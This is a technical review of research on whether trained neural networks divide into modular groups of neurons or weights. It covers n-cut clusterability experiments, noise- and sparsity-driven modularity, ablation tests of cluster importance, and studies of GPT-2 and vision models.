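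A modular network needs a mixture of strong and weak connections, but that mixture doesn't guarantee that the strong ones fall into groups. To look for groups, Wang kept the 1,051 connections among GPT-2 small's 144 heads that were exceptionally strong compared with those between other pairs the same number of layers apart. He then divided the heads with the Louvain method, which searches for a partition with a high modularity Q. This gave five communities, and the partition was stable across ten runs with different random starts.

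These communities are more informative than a low n-cut in a deep CNN because comparing each connection with others that span the same number of layers removes much of the effect of depth. Every community extends over at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the communities are not blocks of consecutive layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's known induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. Switching off this community removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy in this way, while switching off random sets of heads matched for size and layer removed a median of 1.9 percent.

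Wang tests individual connections against chance, but the main text does not compare the five communities with those of a rearranged graph, the main comparison that the earlier image-network studies relied on. That comparison matters because Louvain also finds communities with a positive Q in random graphs. In the larger models, one community can contain over half of the heads in a layer, which makes it less useful as a small part to study alone.

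### Newer and larger models

Measurements on more recent models have used other kinds of graph. Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B using graphs whose edges are correlations between the activations of stream coordinates. For each layer, they kept the 20 strongest correlations of every coordinate, positive or negative, and found between 6 and 87 communities. They found communities in this range even in OLMo before any training, so some of the grouping comes from the architecture. This is a good reason not to treat communities in a trained model as evidence of what it has learned.

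*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates modularity for several Qwen models, including one with 14 billion parameters, using graphs whose nodes are attention heads rather than neurons. It builds the graphs from two scores for how heads interact, one for how they preserve information and one for how they combine it. The graphs based on preserving information had more distinct communities, so even within one model the measured modularity depends on what the edges represent.

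*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) examines the weights of a language model whose unusual architecture is designed to resemble networks of neurons in the brain. It reports that a graph with positive modularity appears in the model's weight matrices during training. The supporting evidence includes a few neurons with very many connections and a dense core surrounded by a sparse periphery. The paper considers both consistent with modularity, but a single core differs from several separate groups, and positive modularity alone would not distinguish the model from a random network.

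No one appears to have published a measurement of how well the neurons of a current large language model divide into groups by their weights. Developers keep the weights of many leading models private, but some large models are open. Wang computed the connections between neurons in one of these, Pythia-6.9B, in 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But dividing its more than 500,000 neurons into groups would take far more work, and someone would first have to decide which of the 130 billion connections to count.

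## Why training produces clusterable weights

After training, the weights of a fully connected network usually divide into groups better than the same weights shuffled at random, so something about training must arrange them. One possible cause is the optimizer, which calculates each small adjustment to the weights. If many adjustments were enough to produce groups, clusterability would not be evidence about what a network has learned. The other possible causes are learning itself (a reduction in error), pruning, tasks with separable parts, and noise in the neurons' activations. Ordinary training often combines several of these, so identifying a cause requires changing one and holding the rest fixed.

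### Training on random images

Filan and colleagues separated optimization from learning by training MLPs on data with no pattern to learn. They generated 60,000 images of random pixels, gave each a random label from 0 to 9, and trained ten networks with dropout and ten without for the usual 20 epochs (passes through the training data). A network can reduce its error on such data only by memorizing individual images. These networks did not memorize them, and labelled about 10 percent of their training images correctly, no better than guessing.

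Their weights did not become clusterable either. Before pruning, the average n-cut was 10.29 without dropout and 10.27 with it, within the range of 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained networks. Pruning lowered these averages to 9.34 and 9.31, but the shuffles averaged 9.33 and 9.32, and none of the 20 networks had a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffles. Another set of networks, trained for 1,000 epochs, still performed at chance, and their n-cuts before pruning averaged about 10.27.

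To make the labels possible to memorize, the researchers then reduced the dataset to 3,000 images, kept the images in the same order in every epoch, and trained for 100 epochs without pruning and another 100 with it. All ten networks without dropout memorized the whole dataset. Their average n-cut was 10.09 before pruning, slightly below the untrained range, and 8.75 afterwards, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles. Each network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

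With the study's standard batches of 128 images, the networks that memorized the data received about 2,400 adjustments before pruning, compared with about 9,400 for the networks that learned nothing in 20 epochs and about 469,000 for those that trained for 1,000 epochs. The amount of optimization therefore cannot explain the difference.

This is good evidence that clusterability in MLPs depends on learning, but it doesn't show why. When labels are unlearnable, the adjustments for different images largely cancel out, so the weights may stay close to their starting values. Learning might produce clusters because clustered weights are useful for the task, or because it moves the weights a long way in a consistent direction. The published tables don't include how far the weights moved, which would help distinguish these explanations.

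Dropout made memorization harder for the networks trained to memorize the data, and their average training accuracy was only 21 percent. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.82, compared with 8.98 for the shuffles, and six of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. Dropout raises the clusterability of MLPs trained on real images, but apparently not when it prevents networks from learning.

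Random images have no strokes, shapes or other parts for groups of neurons to specialize in. Yet the gap between the memorizing networks and their shuffled versions was 0.41, larger than the 0.30 gap for pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout. A network can therefore be clearly more clusterable than chance without having learned any meaningful structure in its data. Blank border pixels might explain the gap for MNIST, but they can't explain it here because random images have none.

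### What pruning adds

Pruning lowered the n-cuts of the networks that had learned nothing by almost 1, but shuffled versions of those networks had equally low n-cuts. So pruning alone makes a network easier to divide only because it leaves fewer connections. In MLPs that have learned something, pruning also seems to make the arrangement of the weights more clusterable. For MNIST networks trained without dropout, the gap in n-cut between the networks and their shuffled versions grows from about 0.14 before pruning to 0.30 afterwards.

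However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning. Filan and colleagues scored each MLP once before pruning and again after 20 more epochs of combined training and pruning, so the extra training may have contributed to the wider gap. Separating the two effects would require networks trained for all 40 epochs without pruning, which the published results do not include. The effect also depends on the architecture, since pruning made small CNNs less clusterable relative to their shuffles.

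Training can make weights slightly more clusterable even without pruning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that brains are poor evidence on whether task performance alone favours modules, because brains also have to save energy. The unpruned MNIST networks trained without regularization had no such constraint, and they were still slightly more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves.

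### Tasks with separable parts

Another hypothesis is that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things. Filan and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that use similar images but differ in how much separate processing helps.

For MLPs, the researchers narrowed two MNIST digits and placed them side by side in one image. In the "same" version, both digits belong to the same class and the correct answer is that class, so a network can succeed by reading either half. In the "summed" version, the digits are independent and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 next to a 6 gives 3. A network could recognize each digit with a separate group of neurons and combine the results at the end. The researchers made the same two versions from Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, using class numbers in place of digits.

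Side-by-side images suit a CNN less well because its filters respond to a pattern in either half. For CNNs, the researchers instead stacked the two images in separate input channels, like the red and green channels of a colour picture.

They also trained MLPs to calculate 512 polynomials in x and y. Each polynomial is a sum of some of the nine terms 1, x, y, xy, x², y², x²y, xy² and x²y². Each non-constant term appears in 256 of the polynomials, so a network could calculate the terms somewhat independently and then reuse them.

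The table gives the average n-cut of five trained networks, the average n-cut of their shuffles and, in brackets, how many of the five had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles.

| Network and task | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits, same | 10.04, 10.10 (2) | 8.92, 9.04 (3) |
| MLP, digits, summed | 9.87, 10.31 (5) | 8.46, 9.18 (5) |
| MLP, clothing, same | 9.78, 9.92 (4) | 8.45, 8.80 (4) |
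| MLP, clothing, summed | 9.88, 10.25 (5) | 8.64, 9.05 (5) |
| CNN, stacked digits, same | 10.70, 10.68 (0) | 10.35, 9.97 (0) |
| CNN, stacked digits, summed | 10.55, 10.58 (1) | 10.23, 10.02 (0) |
| CNN, stacked clothing, same | 10.70, 10.70 (0) | 10.33, 10.11 (0) |
| CNN, stacked clothing, summed | 10.52, 10.57 (3) | 9.95, 9.99 (0) |
| MLP, polynomials | 9.81, 10.19 (5) | 8.01, 9.30 (5) |

The digit results fit the hypothesis well. After pruning, the gap between the MLPs and their shuffles was 0.72 for the summed task and 0.11 for the same-class task. With clothing, the gaps were nearly equal (0.41 and 0.35), and the networks trained on the same-class task had the lower n-cut. Separable parts therefore increased clusterability relative to shuffles, much more for digits than for clothing, but did not reliably increase absolute clusterability.

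The two versions also differ in difficulty, with pruned MLPs scoring 99.5 percent on the same-class digits and 94 percent on the summed ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the size of the gap well, because the summed clothing task was much harder still (72 percent) and had a smaller gap. But the comparison doesn't show that the clusters correspond to the two halves of the image. Clune and colleagues checked whether the left and right inputs landed in different groups in their earlier experiments on simulated evolution, but Filan and colleagues report no such check.

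The effect on CNNs was weak. In all four comparisons, networks trained on the summed task had lower n-cuts than those trained on the same-class task, by 0.12 to 0.38. But only four of the 20 scores for the summed task were below those of all the shuffles, and none of the four came from a pruned network. The graph of a CNN omits the input layer and therefore the connections from the two separate images.

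Among the MLPs trained without regularization, those that learned the polynomials had the largest gap, 1.29 after pruning. On average, 67 percent of a cluster's weight was on connections to other clusters, compared with 78 percent in the shuffled networks. The result has no matched control, though, such as a task with 512 outputs that do not share terms. The polynomial networks had two inputs and 512 outputs, while the image classifiers had 784 inputs and ten outputs, so the shape of the network may partly explain the gap.

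### A prediction that failed

If regions of a network specialize in different types of input, a network trained on a mixture of two unrelated datasets should be more clusterable than networks trained on either dataset alone. Filan and colleagues tested this prediction with MNIST and LINES, an artificial dataset in which the network counts white vertical lines on a black background. They used two mixtures, one with images from both datasets in every class and one with classes 0 to 4 from LINES and classes 5 to 9 from MNIST.

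| Training data | n-cut without dropout | n-cut with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| LINES | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Mixture, shared classes | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Mixture, separate classes | 8.26 | 7.78 |

All the mixtures scored between the two original datasets. The mixture with separate classes seems better suited to specialized regions, but it was the less clusterable of the two.

The researchers were cautious about generalizing from this result. LINES is very artificial, and networks trained on it with dropout classified only 30 percent of test images correctly. There are also two reasons not to reject specialization entirely. Lines and digits arrive through the same pixels, so even regions specialized for each would have to share inputs, while regions specialized for the two halves of a side-by-side image would not. The mixture results also include no shuffles, so differences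 in weight sizes could have affected the scores.

The low score for LINES is hard to explain, since counting lines has no more obvious parts than recognizing digits. In his dissertation, Filan calls the results about which datasets induce clusterability ambiguous and "not predicted by any simple theory". Image classifiers trained on separable tasks are sometimes more clusterable, but there is no good evidence that separable tasks are the main cause of clusterability.

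### Noise that grows with activity

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) used a task whose parts were known exactly. A small MLP received four numbers and had to produce four outputs, each a different nonlinear function of a single input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with a leaky ReLU that leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a tenth. The ideal modular solution is four separate channels, but ordinary training finds solutions that mix the inputs in early layers and undo the mixing later.

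During training, the researchers added random noise with variance 0.01 × |h|^α to each neuron's activation h. With α = 0, the noise is equally strong for every neuron. With α = 1, its variance grows in proportion to activity, as it roughly does in some biological neurons (Poisson noise), and with α = 2, its standard deviation does (multiplicative noise). Networks trained with α = 1 or 2 developed four separate channels, while those trained without noise or with α = 0 mixed their inputs. Since only the form of the noise changed, this is clear evidence that noise that grows with activation can cause modular wiring, at least in a small network with a fully separable task.

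The effect works through the training error. A neuron's noise reaches the next layer through its outgoing weights, so in a network with one hidden layer it adds an expected squared error of

σ² Σ (outgoing weight)² × |h|^α

where σ² is the strength of the noise (0.01 here) and the sum runs over all outgoing weights of all hidden neurons. Training reduces the total error and therefore favours solutions in which highly active neurons have small outgoing weights. If α = 0, the activity drops out of the formula and only an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights remains.

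Suppose a network has to pass on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. It can give each input its own neuron, or it can mix them, using one neuron for (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and another for (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and recover the inputs later. In both cases, each neuron's squared outgoing weights add up to 1, so noise with α = 0 increases the loss by the same amount. The neurons' average squared activations are also the same, so in a linear network, mixing doesn't increase the loss from noise with α = 2 either.

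This changes if the neurons use ReLUs and the network adds a bias to keep each signal above zero. A neuron that carries one input needs a bias of 2, but the mixed signals range from about −2.83 to 2.83 and need a bias of about 2.83. The average squared activation is then 5.33 without mixing and 9.33 with it, so mixing increases the error from noise by 75 percent. The example is only a partial explanation, because a network could also carry each signal with a pair of neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and mixing would then add no error.

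Qian and colleagues conclude that the nonlinearity and the bias are probably essential, because a linear network without biases, trained with multiplicative noise to copy four inputs, did not become modular. But this control removed the nonlinearity and the biases together and also simplified the task. In another test, they replaced the ReLU with tanh or sigmoid, which flatten out for large inputs, and the wiring was less modular. This suggests that the shape of the nonlinearity matters, but they did not test the bias separately.

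Nonlinearity is also unnecessary in one special case. Linear networks with one hidden layer became modular under Poisson noise when only one input at a time was nonzero. The example above shows why. If x₂ is zero, a neuron dedicated to x₁ has an activation of |x₁|, while the two mixed neurons have a total activation of √2 × |x₁|, about 41 percent more.

The networks still became modular when the researchers removed the noise and instead added a formula of the same form to the training error as a penalty. The modularity therefore comes from penalizing the combination of high activity and strong outgoing weights, not from the randomness itself.

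### Counting the modules

Qian and colleagues used the cosine similarity between neurons' incoming weights, ignoring signs, instead of the n-cut. They calculated it for every pair of neurons in a layer to form a matrix S, then calculated the Laplacian I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the row totals of S. As in ordinary spectral clustering, each well-separated group gives an eigenvalue near zero, so they took the number of eigenvalues before the largest gap as the number of modules.

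If two neurons in a four-neuron layer receive only the first input and the other two receive only the second, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so the layer has two modules. If all four neurons receive both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which indicates a single module.

Like the earlier work of Watanabe and colleagues, this method finds neurons in one layer with similar wiring, so its results are not comparable with the n-cuts of 8 or 9 for image classifiers. The pattern is much cleaner, though, with four eigenvalues close to zero and a large gap to the fifth in the networks trained with activity-dependent noise.

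In a further test, networks trained with the penalty mixed signals only where the task required it. The researchers blended either two of the four inputs before applying the functions or two of the outputs afterwards. With early blending, the first layer had three modules and later layers had four. With late blending, the network kept four channels until the last step.

Learning a task's modular structure takes a lot of data. A network can learn that an output doesn't depend on an input only if its training data includes enough similar examples in which that input changes. The number of examples required therefore grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. If the examples had to cover every combination of five values per input, going from four inputs to eight would require 625 times as many. This may help explain why ordinary training rarely produces clean modules even when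 the task is modular.

### Robustness and generalization

Qian and colleagues also claim two practical benefits, with evidence from different kinds of network. One is robustness to noise. They trained some networks with their penalty and others with L2 regularization, and added multiplicative noise only during testing. Given enough training data, the networks trained with the penalty made smaller errors, and this advantage appeared as their wiring became modular. One reason could be that a mixed network relies on unwanted signals cancelling out, and noise disrupts the cancellation. But the penalty comes from a formula for the error that noise causes, so it may improve robustness directly. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit is due to modularity.

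The evidence on compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts, comes from networks that were modular by design. The researchers gave each of two inputs its own block of neurons and joined the blocks in later layers. They trained this network on two opposite quarters of a circle and tested it on the other two. Its error on the test quarters was nearly as low as on the training quarters, while fully connected networks did much worse. In a related experiment with 20 networks per condition, two or three of the modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training data but failed elsewhere. These results show that built-in modules can help when they match the task, but not that modules produced by noise have the same benefit.

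### Noise as an explanation of dropout

Dropout is also noise that grows with activity, because switching off a neuron removes its whole activation, h. If a neuron is off with probability p, the average squared disturbance is p × h², which grows with h² as it does for multiplicative noise. Qian and colleagues switched off 5 percent of neurons at a time and again found modular wiring.

This may explain why dropout makes MLPs trained on images more clusterable. Filan and colleagues switched off half the neurons in their MLPs. With the usual rescaling, which doubles the remaining activations, dropout changes each activation by its full size. The noise added in the four-function experiment was typically a tenth as large.

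The explanation remains untested for image classifiers, whose tasks don't divide into known, independent functions. It also cannot be complete, because MLPs trained without dropout were still more clusterable than versions with their weights shuffled, while small CNNs trained with dropout mostly were not. A direct test would train the same classifiers with two equally strong types of noise, one that grows with activity and one that doesn't, then compare each network's clusterability with that of its shuffled versions.

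### Several tasks and sparse weights

*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks than when they learned only one. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons increased modularity, as measured by two kinds of spectral clustering. The resulting networks also had sparser weights, which may partly explain the increase.

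In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) varied sparsity directly by training MLPs with L1 penalties of different strengths. Each MLP performed five calculations at once on the same pair of binary numbers. To measure specialization, they estimated how much removing each weight would change each of the five answers. Their score is higher when the important weights each affect mainly one calculation.

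The L1 penalty caused the specialization in these networks. In the weights leading into the third hidden layer, the median specialization score over 30 networks was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak one and 0.88 with one five times as strong. Doubling the stronger penalty brought no further increase. The weights leading into the first hidden layer remained much less specialized. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without making many of them zero, produced less specialization in the later layers than L1 did.

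L1 had a very different effect on the wiring of image classifiers. Pruned networks trained with it were far less clusterable than shuffled versions of the same networks. The two findings are compatible because Shi and colleagues measured what individual weights do, not whether the neurons form separate groups. Two neurons can take part in several calculations even if the weight connecting them affects only one.

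## Testing whether the groups do distinct jobs

An n-cut describes only wiring, so finding out what the clusters do requires running the network. Hod and colleagues derived a test from an idealized modular network, in which each group of neurons performs one sub-task, no other group performs that sub-task, and good performance requires every sub-task. Switching off a group should then harm performance, a property the researchers call importance. The neurons in a group should also respond to related input features, a property the researchers call coherence. Neither property guarantees that a person could name the group's job, but a computer can measure both without human judgement.

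### Clusters and their random counterparts

Hod and colleagues partitioned each network with spectral clustering, using 16 clusters for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They clustered both a weight graph and a correlation graph, each across the whole network and layer by layer, which gave four partitions of each network.

Clustering the whole network can produce clusters that span several layers, and neurons in different layers tend to represent different things. The researchers therefore split each cluster by layer into subclusters. When they clustered each layer separately, they set the number of clusters to match the number of subclusters the network-wide method had produced in that layer. They skipped subclusters that contained a single neuron or an entire layer.

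For each remaining subcluster, they drew 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer. This controls for the subcluster's size and for how critical its layer is, either of which could explain why switching it off does damage. It doesn't control for total connection weight, which can be lower in the random groups, so a subcluster of strongly connected neurons could look important just because such neurons usually matter.

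### Measuring importance and coherence

To measure importance, the researchers set all weights into and out of a subcluster to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on test images. They measured coherence in three ways:

- **Class range** is the difference between the largest and smallest loss of accuracy across the classes. It would be large for a group that only helps to recognize cats.
- **Visualization score** is the total response of the group to an image that an optimizer has adjusted to excite all its neurons at once. One image can strongly excite neurons that look for related features, but not neurons that look for conflicting ones.
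- **Output entropy** measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes when it receives that same image. Low entropy means that the image resembles one class, which links the group to that class.

Class range and output entropy therefore test for a connection to class labels, while the visualization score can detect any shared feature of the input.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

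Each subcluster gets a rank from 1 to 20 among itself and its 19 random groups, with 1 for the most important or coherent. Rank r corresponds to a percentile p of (r − 0.5)/20, so the possible values run from 0.025 to 0.975. For n subclusters, the Fisher statistic is

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

If the subclusters are no different from random groups, every rank is equally likely and the expected value is 0.98. A higher value indicates more top ranks than expected by chance. The logarithm gives top ranks far more weight than low ones, since a first place adds 3.69 to the sum and a last place adds only 0.03.

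The effect measure compares the sizes of measurements instead of their ranks. It averages 2x/(x + μ) over the subclusters, where x is a subcluster's measurement and μ is the mean measurement of its random groups. The result lies between 0 and 2 and equals 1 if x always equals μ. A value of 1.05 corresponds to measurements about 10 percent above those of random groups.

Suppose a network has five subclusters, and switching off a random group lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on average. Switching off either of two subclusters lowers accuracy by 8 points, and each ranks first. Switching off any one of the other three lowers it by 0.5 points, and each ranks 16th. The Fisher statistic is (2 × 3.69 + 3 × 0.25)/5 = 1.63, well above 0.98. The effect measure is (2 × 1.6 + 3 × 0.4)/5 = 0.88, which is below 1.

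The partition contains more groups of high importance than chance would produce, but most of its groups matter less than random groups. Hod and colleagues count this as a positive result because the method has found some specialized groups.

However, an effect measure somewhat below 1 is weak evidence that the subclusters are unimportant. The five subclusters do 3.5 points of damage on average, compared with 2 for random groups. This difference doesn't show in the score because the formula compresses large values: a group that does four times the usual damage scores 1.6 instead of 4. The average score can also fall below 1 when the subclusters are no different from random groups. For example, if random groups do either 0 or 4 points of damage with equal probability, another such group scores 0 or 1.33, for an average of 0.67.

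To test significance, the researchers multiplied the Fisher statistic by 2n and compared the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. In the example, this gives a p-value of about 0.09, so five subclusters would be too few to rule out chance. For the smaller networks, they trained five copies per condition and combined the p-values. They then corrected for the number of tests, which set the significance threshold at 0.025.

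### Important groups, but not class detectors

Each cell in the table gives the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure. A dagger marks Fisher statistics significantly above 0.98. An effect measure above 1 means more importance or coherence, except in the output entropy column, where a value below 1 means more coherence.

| Network | Basis and scope of clustering | Loss of accuracy | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
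|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Weights, network | 2.13†, 1.12 | 0.91, 0.70 | 1.32†, 1.00 | 0.92, 1.11 |
| | Weights, layer | 2.05†, 1.06 | 0.91, 0.68 | 1.21†, 1.02 | 1.23†, 0.93 |
| | Activations, network | 1.46†, 0.88 | 1.00, 0.65 | 1.34†, 1.02 | 1.15†, 1.00 |
| | Activations, layer | 1.69†, 0.93 | 1.03, 0.69 | 1.36†, 1.03 | 1.12†, 1.01 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Weights, network | 1.29†, 0.84 | 0.84, 0.53 | 1.10, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.03 |
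| | Weights, layer | 1.10, 0.81 | 0.94, 0.64 | 1.02, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.01 |
| | Activations, network | 1.73†, 1.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 1.09, 0.93 | 0.90, 1.03 |
| | Activations, layer | 1.46†, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.63 | 1.05, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights, network | 1.50†, 0.68 | 2.12†, 0.41 | 1.46†, 0.87 | 0.99, 1.12 |
| | Weights, layer | 1.15†, 0.81 | 1.27†, 0.69 | 1.00, 1.01 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| | Activations, network | 1.40†, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.68 | 2.34†, 1.33 | 1.08, 0.95 |
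| | Activations, layer | 1.56†, 0.96 | 1.03, 0.70 | 2.67†, 1.38 | 1.12†, 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights, network | 2.54†, 1.21 | 0.49, 0.79 | 1.72†, 1.04 | 1.19, 1.00 |
| | Weights, layer | 2.15†, 1.17 | 0.56, 0.83 | 1.90†, 1.08 | 1.06, 0.99 |
| | Activations, network | 1.89†, 1.13 | 0.63, 0.86 | 1.83†, 1.07 | 1.07, 1.00 |
| | Activations, layer | 1.66†, 1.06 | 0.70, 0.88 | 1.85†, 1.06 | 0.98, 1.00 |
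| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights, network | – | – | 1.91†, 1.06 | 1.03, 1.00 |
| | Weights, layer | – | – | 2.23†, 1.10 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| | Activations, network | – | – | 1.87†, 1.05 | 1.10, 1.00 |
| | Activations, layer | – | – | 2.01†, 1.08 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights, network | 1.42†, 0.93 | 1.13, 0.96 | – | – |
| | Weights, layer | 1.29†, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.97 | – | – |
| | Activations, network | 1.30†, 0.98 | 0.92, 0.98 | – | – |
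| | Activations, layer | 1.31†, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.97 | – | – |

In 19 of 20 tests of importance, unusually many subclusters ranked near the top for loss of accuracy. But the effect measure was more than two standard errors above 1 in only five tests, four of them on VGG-16. The partitions therefore usually contain some very important groups, though the typical group is often no more important than a random one.

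The visualization score was significant in 15 of 20 tests. Hod and colleagues call the subclusters reliably coherent by this measure, but the score was not significant for any of the four partitions of the small CNNs. Filan and colleagues had found that similar small CNNs were mostly no more clusterable than shuffled versions of the same networks, so there may have been little structure to find. Subclusters in the ImageNet networks scored only modestly higher than random groups, by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

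There is little sign of groups dedicated to particular classes. Class range was significant in two of 20 tests and output entropy in four. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistic for class range was only 0.49 to 0.70, so switching off a subcluster hurt the classes more evenly than switching off random neurons did. If these groups have jobs, those jobs probably involve features that many classes share. The exception is the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by weights, in which some subclusters mattered much more for certain classes than for others.

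The results don't seem to depend on using 16 clusters. With 8 or 12, the tests on the CIFAR-10 networks mostly gave results in the same direction.

### Weights or activations

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between clustering by weights and clustering by activations. This is a fair summary of the importance results, where clustering by weights gave higher Fisher statistics in the MLPs and VGG-16, and clustering by activations gave higher ones in the small CNNs.

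On the visualization score, clustering by activations did far better than clustering by weights on CIFAR-10, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 compared with 1.46 and 1.00. Part of this advantage is almost built in, because clustering by activations groups neurons that tend to rise and fall together, and such neurons are easy to excite with a single image. Weight clustering has no such advantage because it never runs the network on data, so its success on both ImageNet VGGs is better evidence that wiring and function are related.

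A less interesting explanation is that some neurons are near-copies of each other. Clustering will probably put these neurons together, and one image will excite them all. Switching them all off removes their function completely, whereas switching off a random group usually leaves some copies in place.

Hod and colleagues tried to check this with VGGs trained without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer copies. They report that the subclusters were still important and coherent. However, their tables for these networks give the same 16 values for the ablation and visualization tests, so at least one set must be wrong. The standard errors resemble those of the other visualization results, which suggests that the ablation results are missing. Near-copies therefore remain a possible explanation.

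### A screen for groups worth inspecting

Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen a network. An analyst can cluster the weights without any data, switch off each subcluster in turn, and inspect only those whose removal does more damage than removing any of their random counterparts. About one subcluster in 20 would pass by chance, so a network with 200 subclusters would produce about ten false positives. Using more random groups per subcluster would allow a stricter cutoff.

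The screen doesn't show which sub-task a group performs or how one group uses the results of another. The job of an important and coherent group might still be impossible to describe. The analyst has to look for that job separately, for instance by studying the images that activate the group.

The researchers knew what to look for in one case, MLPs trained on the summed version of the side-by-side digits that Filan and colleagues also used. They visualized the pixels to which each first-layer group responded. Almost all the groups responded mainly to one half of the image, and more selectively than random groups did. The clusterability experiments on the same task did not check whether clusters matched the two halves, so this result partly fills that gap. However, it is a visual illustration without a statistical test, and it covers only the first layer.

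### Branches in vision models

Some vision models have separate branches, sequences of layers that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh et al., 2021) examined which features each branch learns. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the first two layers are divided into two branches. One branch learned black-and-white edge detectors and the other learned colour detectors. The same split appeared after retraining, in other architectures with two early branches, and on a different set of photographs.

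The researchers also had hand-made labels for many neurons in InceptionV1, a later classifier with four-way branches. In one layer, all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with 96 of 480 neurons. If features were assigned to branches at random, the probabilities of these groupings would be below 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰, respectively. These probabilities are too small for chance to be a plausible explanation, even if the researchers picked the most striking examples.

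These branches also use larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain fairly similar features, yet branches with the same filter size specialised in colour in one layer and curves in the other. They suggest instead a feedback loop in which early neurons in a branch learn features that its later neurons can use, and the later neurons come to rely on those features.

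Branches are part of the architecture, so their specialization doesn't show that an ordinary layer contains groups. To test that, the researchers took the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of an InceptionV1, which have no branches, and used a singular value decomposition to find the main differences in how neurons connect. The largest difference separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. This links the weights directly to recognizable features, but the result covers only the start of the network, and the researchers didn't compare it with shuffled weights.

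### Two meanings of a shared function

Two neurons might both detect a loop at the top of a digit, but one might push the network towards answering 8 and the other towards 9. Whether they belong in the same group depends on how the researcher defines function. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much the definition matters in 249 trained MNIST classifiers.

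They measured "upstream" similarity by how two neurons' activations vary together across images and by whether the same changes to the pixels affect both. They measured "downstream" similarity by whether the neurons change the outputs in similar ways and whether each neuron's effect on the error depends on the other's activation. They used each of these four measures with and without normalization, which made eight. For each of the eight, they divided every hidden layer into clusters by searching for the division with the highest modularity Q.

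The upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Training reduced this difference only slightly, judging by a comparison with 500 untrained networks. Neurons that respond to the same feature therefore may not contribute to the output in the same way. The tests by Hod and colleagues cover both sides to some extent, since the visualization score concerns what drives a group and ablation concerns what the group affects.

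Dropout raised Q much more than L1 or L2 regularization did, although Lange and colleagues had also expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. The researchers suggest that this redundancy also explains why dropout makes weights more clusterable. If so, some clusters in networks trained with dropout are groups of redundant neurons, which may share a single job that fewer neurons could do.

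### Starting from the job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected to clustering neurons. They argued for looking for groups of weights instead, because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights. They also reversed the order of the test by first choosing a sub-task, then looking for the weights that a trained network needs for it.

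Their method freezes the network and trains a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Training rewards good performance on the sub-task and penalizes the number of weights kept. To test whether the kept weights are needed only for that sub-task, the researchers invert the mask, which removes those weights, and measure what the network can still do. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a mask could produce a solution that the full network does not use. The inverted mask helps guard against this because it shows what the network loses without those weights.

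In one experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A network with reusable modules would need only one adder, but a fully connected network learned addition twice. Removing the weights for the first pair reduced its accuracy on that pair to 20 percent, but it still added the second pair correctly 94 percent of the time. Another network had to either add or multiply the same two numbers. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between.

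Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks often use separate groups of weights for different functions, but rarely reuse a group when the same function is needed again. They also concluded that sharing inputs and outputs predicts shared weights better than task similarity does. Finding a group that performs a function therefore doesn't show that it is the only one, and switching it off might leave another copy working.

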